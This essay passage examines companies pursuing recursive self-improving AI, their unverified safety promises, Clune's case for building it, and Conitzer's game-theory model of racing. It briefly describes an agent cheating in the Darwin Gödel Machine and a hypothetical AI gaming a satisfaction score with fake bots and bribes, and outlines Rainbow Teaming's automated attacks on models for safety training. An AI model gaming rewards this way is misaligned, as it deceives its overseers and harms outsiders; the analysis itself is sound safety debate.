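The case for safety therefore depends partly on the claim that mixed teams of people and AI are faster. As long as they are, even a company that cares only about winning has a reason to keep people involved. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways, which would weaken that reason just as people's involvement became more important. They also expect successful co-improvement to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself. They want people to remain part of all decisions after that, but they do not say what would stop a company from leaving people out.

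Some investors are already funding AI that needs less human involvement. DCVC's *Recursive Superintelligence*, an investor's page about a company it funds, describes the aim as AI that improves itself "without continuous input from human researchers". The page also says the company prioritizes safety.

### A promise to keep safety ahead

Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company plans only one product, a safe superintelligence. It promises to develop safety and capability "in tandem", and to increase capability as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It also says its business model protects it from short-term commercial pressure.

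The company has published almost nothing that would let outsiders check this. The forecasting group FutureSearch sums up the company's record as "No model, no product, no paper." An investor had said a model would appear in August 2026, but none had appeared by November 25.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), a July deal with the chipmaker Nvidia will give the company about ten times as much computing power. Nvidia invested after seeing some of Safe Superintelligence's secret research, and said the company had reached significant milestones. As an investor and supplier, Nvidia is hardly an independent judge.

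The company may also be less protected from commercial pressure than it hoped. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. It also reports speculation that the company has found a way for a model to keep changing its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it reads. If so, a safety test before release would be weak evidence of how the model would behave after months of use. A consultant quoted by Globes warns that constant learning could change such a model in unexpected ways, and sees no proof that it would be safer than others.

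Outsiders cannot tell whether Safe Superintelligence has kept or broken its promise, because the company has not said how it measures safety or what safety has to stay ahead of. To make such a promise checkable, a company would have to name the tests, set the results it needs before each large increase in computing power, and commit to stopping if it falls short. A company might reasonably fear that publishing its methods would help less careful rivals, but it could show them to an independent evaluator in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR.

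### Why Clune helped to found Recursive

Recursive Superintelligence, now usually called Recursive, has told the public more about its work. The AI researcher Jeff Clune, one of its founders, worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, writes that he has lost sleep over the question, and gives three reasons for going ahead:

1. Superintelligence could cure diseases, provide abundance and spare the environment, and he thinks these benefits are likely to outweigh the risks.
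2. People will inevitably build self-improving AI, so he can do most good by helping to make it safe.
3. Open-ended search and self-improvement can themselves make AI development safer.

Open-ended search aims to keep producing new and different things instead of finding a single best answer. Clune cites three methods of this kind that he or others at Recursive have worked on. In one, Rainbow Teaming, a program keeps a collection of attacks on a target model, sorted by type of harm and style of attack. A language model writes variations, and the program keeps those that work better than the attacks already in the collection. Developers can then train the target model to resist the collected attacks.

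ReSI's results suggest that this kind of training can make a model much harder to misuse. But such a search collects only the failures its judge recognises. Clune himself has warned that open-ended algorithms carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise people, as one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it cheated.

The same method can also increase capability. If developers replace the attacks with hard programming problems, the search will find what a model cannot yet program, and training on those problems will make it a better programmer. Weston and Foerster treat some gains in capability as gains in safety. They argue that attackers can talk models out of their safety rules because the models do not understand what is happening, so more understanding should help. It might, but a model that understands manipulation better may also be better at manipulating people.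 If a company counts all such work as safety research, it can spend a lot on safety while capability still grows faster.

### What Recursive has released

In October 2026 Recursive released Flint, a free coding model that runs on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, presents it as the company's first step towards superintelligence. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a small team built the model in under four months with help from the Eureka Machine, a system that automates AI research. The system proposes ideas, writes code, runs tests and uses the results to decide what to try next. It contributed to nearly every part of the work, including the training data and the software that runs the finished model.

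The benchmarks Recursive reports for Flint measure coding, following instructions and speed. An earlier version of the research system also set records on three benchmarks, according to Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, and all three measure capability. These results show that automated research can produce a good small model quickly, but not whether the search Clune describes has made Recursive's own systems safer.

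Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, hopes that releasing Flint will calm people's fears because they can see it for themselves. In an interview (Lichtenberg 2026, *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself*), he also argued that Recursive has enough control because its staff define the rewards and environments in which its AI improves. Outsiders can test Flint, whereas they can't test anything from Safe Superintelligence. But the Eureka Machine, not Flint, would do the self-improving, and outsiders can learn little about how it behaves from a finished model.

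Socher's own example shows why defining the rewards may not be enough. A company tells an AI to raise its customer satisfaction score, and the AI creates a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. When the company insists on real customers, the AI gives each caller a $1,000 gift certificate in return for a top rating.

He expects the market to deal with such failures, because a company that has spent billions on a badly misaligned AI will switch it off. That is plausible for the AI with the gift certificates, since it wastes its owner's money and the owner will soon notice. An owner would have much less reason to act if the AI raised profits by harming outsiders, or hid what it was doing. Lichtenberg adds that the argument assumes the AI can still be switched off. Openly released models are harder to switch off. Recursive could not recall Flint if someone found a serious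 fault, because anyone may download and keep a copy.

### Two players deciding whether to start

A company might want to hold back and still go ahead because it expects a rival to do so. Conitzer uses a simple game to find out when this makes sense. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts it gains 1. Each process that somebody starts also causes an expected damage of *r* to both players. If the damages add up, the payoffs are as follows, with yours first:

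| | The other player starts | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| **You hold back** | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, starting changes your own result by 1 − *r*. So you gain by starting if *r* is below 1 and lose by it if *r* is above 1. But if both players start, each also suffers the damage from the other's process, and they are better off than if neither had started only if *r* is below 1/2. Conitzer works through three cases:

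- **If *r* = 1/4,** both players start and each ends up with 1/2.
- **If *r* = 3/4,** both players start and each ends up with −1/2, although each would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.
- **If *r* = 3/2,** neither player starts, because starting would hurt even the player who did it.

The damages from two self-improvement processes might not add together. If self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, two processes are no more dangerous than one. Each player then gets 1 − *r* when both start, and the other payoffs stay the same. With *r* = 3/4, the dilemma disappears because both players start and each gains 1/4.

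With *r* = 3/2, however, two outcomes are stable. If the other player holds back, you do best to hold back too, and you both get 0. If the other player starts, you suffer the damage anyway, so you may as well start and get the benefit. You then both get −1/2, and neither of you can do better by switching alone.

Conitzer compares this with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if they lived there alone. If one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks they could end up in this absurd situation through habit. They used to light tiny candles, which did no harm, and carried on when the shops had only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with each new method, but he thinks they should be able to agree to stop at this one.

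Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between the two versions. If *r* = 3/2 and a second process adds half as much damage as the first, each player gets 1 − 2.25, or −1.25, when both start. That is still better than the −1.5 a player gets by holding back while the other starts. With this *r*, holding back is the best choice whatever the other player does only if the second process adds more than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

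The game covers only the two players, although everyone else would share the damage. It also assumes that each player makes one clear decision, whereas companies may drift into self-improvement gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could make this a clear decision by defining a red line.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the value of *r*, so nobody knows which of these games the companies are playing. Conitzer argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about what would happen. In his working group, the proposed conditions for going ahead ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes, and he wants this cleared up before anyone starts. Jackson begins some of the groundwork in *Drawing the Line on Recursive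 Self-Improvement*, asking how to tell ordinary AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

### If somebody will build it anyway

Clune believes that self-improving AI will come whatever he does, and that people who care about safety should therefore help build it. In Conitzer's game, this belief makes no difference if the benefits to the builder outweigh the damage, because starting is the better choice regardless. The belief matters when *r* is above 1 and the damages are not additive.

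In that case, a player's best choice depends on how likely the other is to start. With *r* = 3/2, starting gives −1/2 whatever the other player does, while holding back gives −3/2 if the other player starts and 0 otherwise. Starting is therefore better if the chance that the other player will start is above one in three. In general, the chance has to be above (*r* − 1)/*r*. With *r* = 10 that is 90%, so a player has to be surer that the other will start when the danger is greater. If each player believes the other will start, both will start, making their beliefs true.

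Clune also thinks that a careful builder would make the outcome safer. Suppose a careless company's process has an expected damage of 3 and a careful company's has 1. If the careful company joins in and the careless one continues, the total rises from 3 to 4. The careful company reduces the total only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of making its rival stop, or if it can make the rival's process more than a third safer, for example by sharing its methods. If its entry speeds up the race, it has to reduce the rival's expected damage by even more.

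The careful company also has to stay careful. Conitzer quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in 2026, as saying that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". This is one person's judgement, but Anthropic has long presented itself as putting safety first. If it has been drawn into a race, newer companies with similar intentions could be too.

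It is also uncertain whether such an AI is inevitable. In the onstage interview that Lichtenberg reports, Socher said that other countries will not slow down until they are ahead, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. But he also dismisses fears of runaway AI because it would still need computing power and supplies. If self-improvement needs a lot of hardware, few organisations can attempt it, which should make an agreement easier to reach and to check.

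An experiment by Conitzer supports the same conclusion. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so with no further help. The resulting model performed poorly, partly because the AI had little computing power. But better algorithms could reduce the amount needed, so this obstacle may not last.

Socher also objects that a pause would mainly serve the leading companies, because slowing everyone equally would preserve their lead. That gives a trailing company a reason to oppose a pause, but it does not show that carrying on would be safer. In both versions of Conitzer's game with *r* = 3/2, each player is better off if neither starts.

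Clune makes a more convincing case for safety research than for building self-improving AI. He and his colleagues developed the search methods he cites before they founded Recursive, and other companies can use them without Recursive joining the race. Some safety research needs access to the most capable systems, because some faults may appear only in them. A company that builds self-improving AI for this reason would have to show which research needs that access and let outsiders check whether it is being done.
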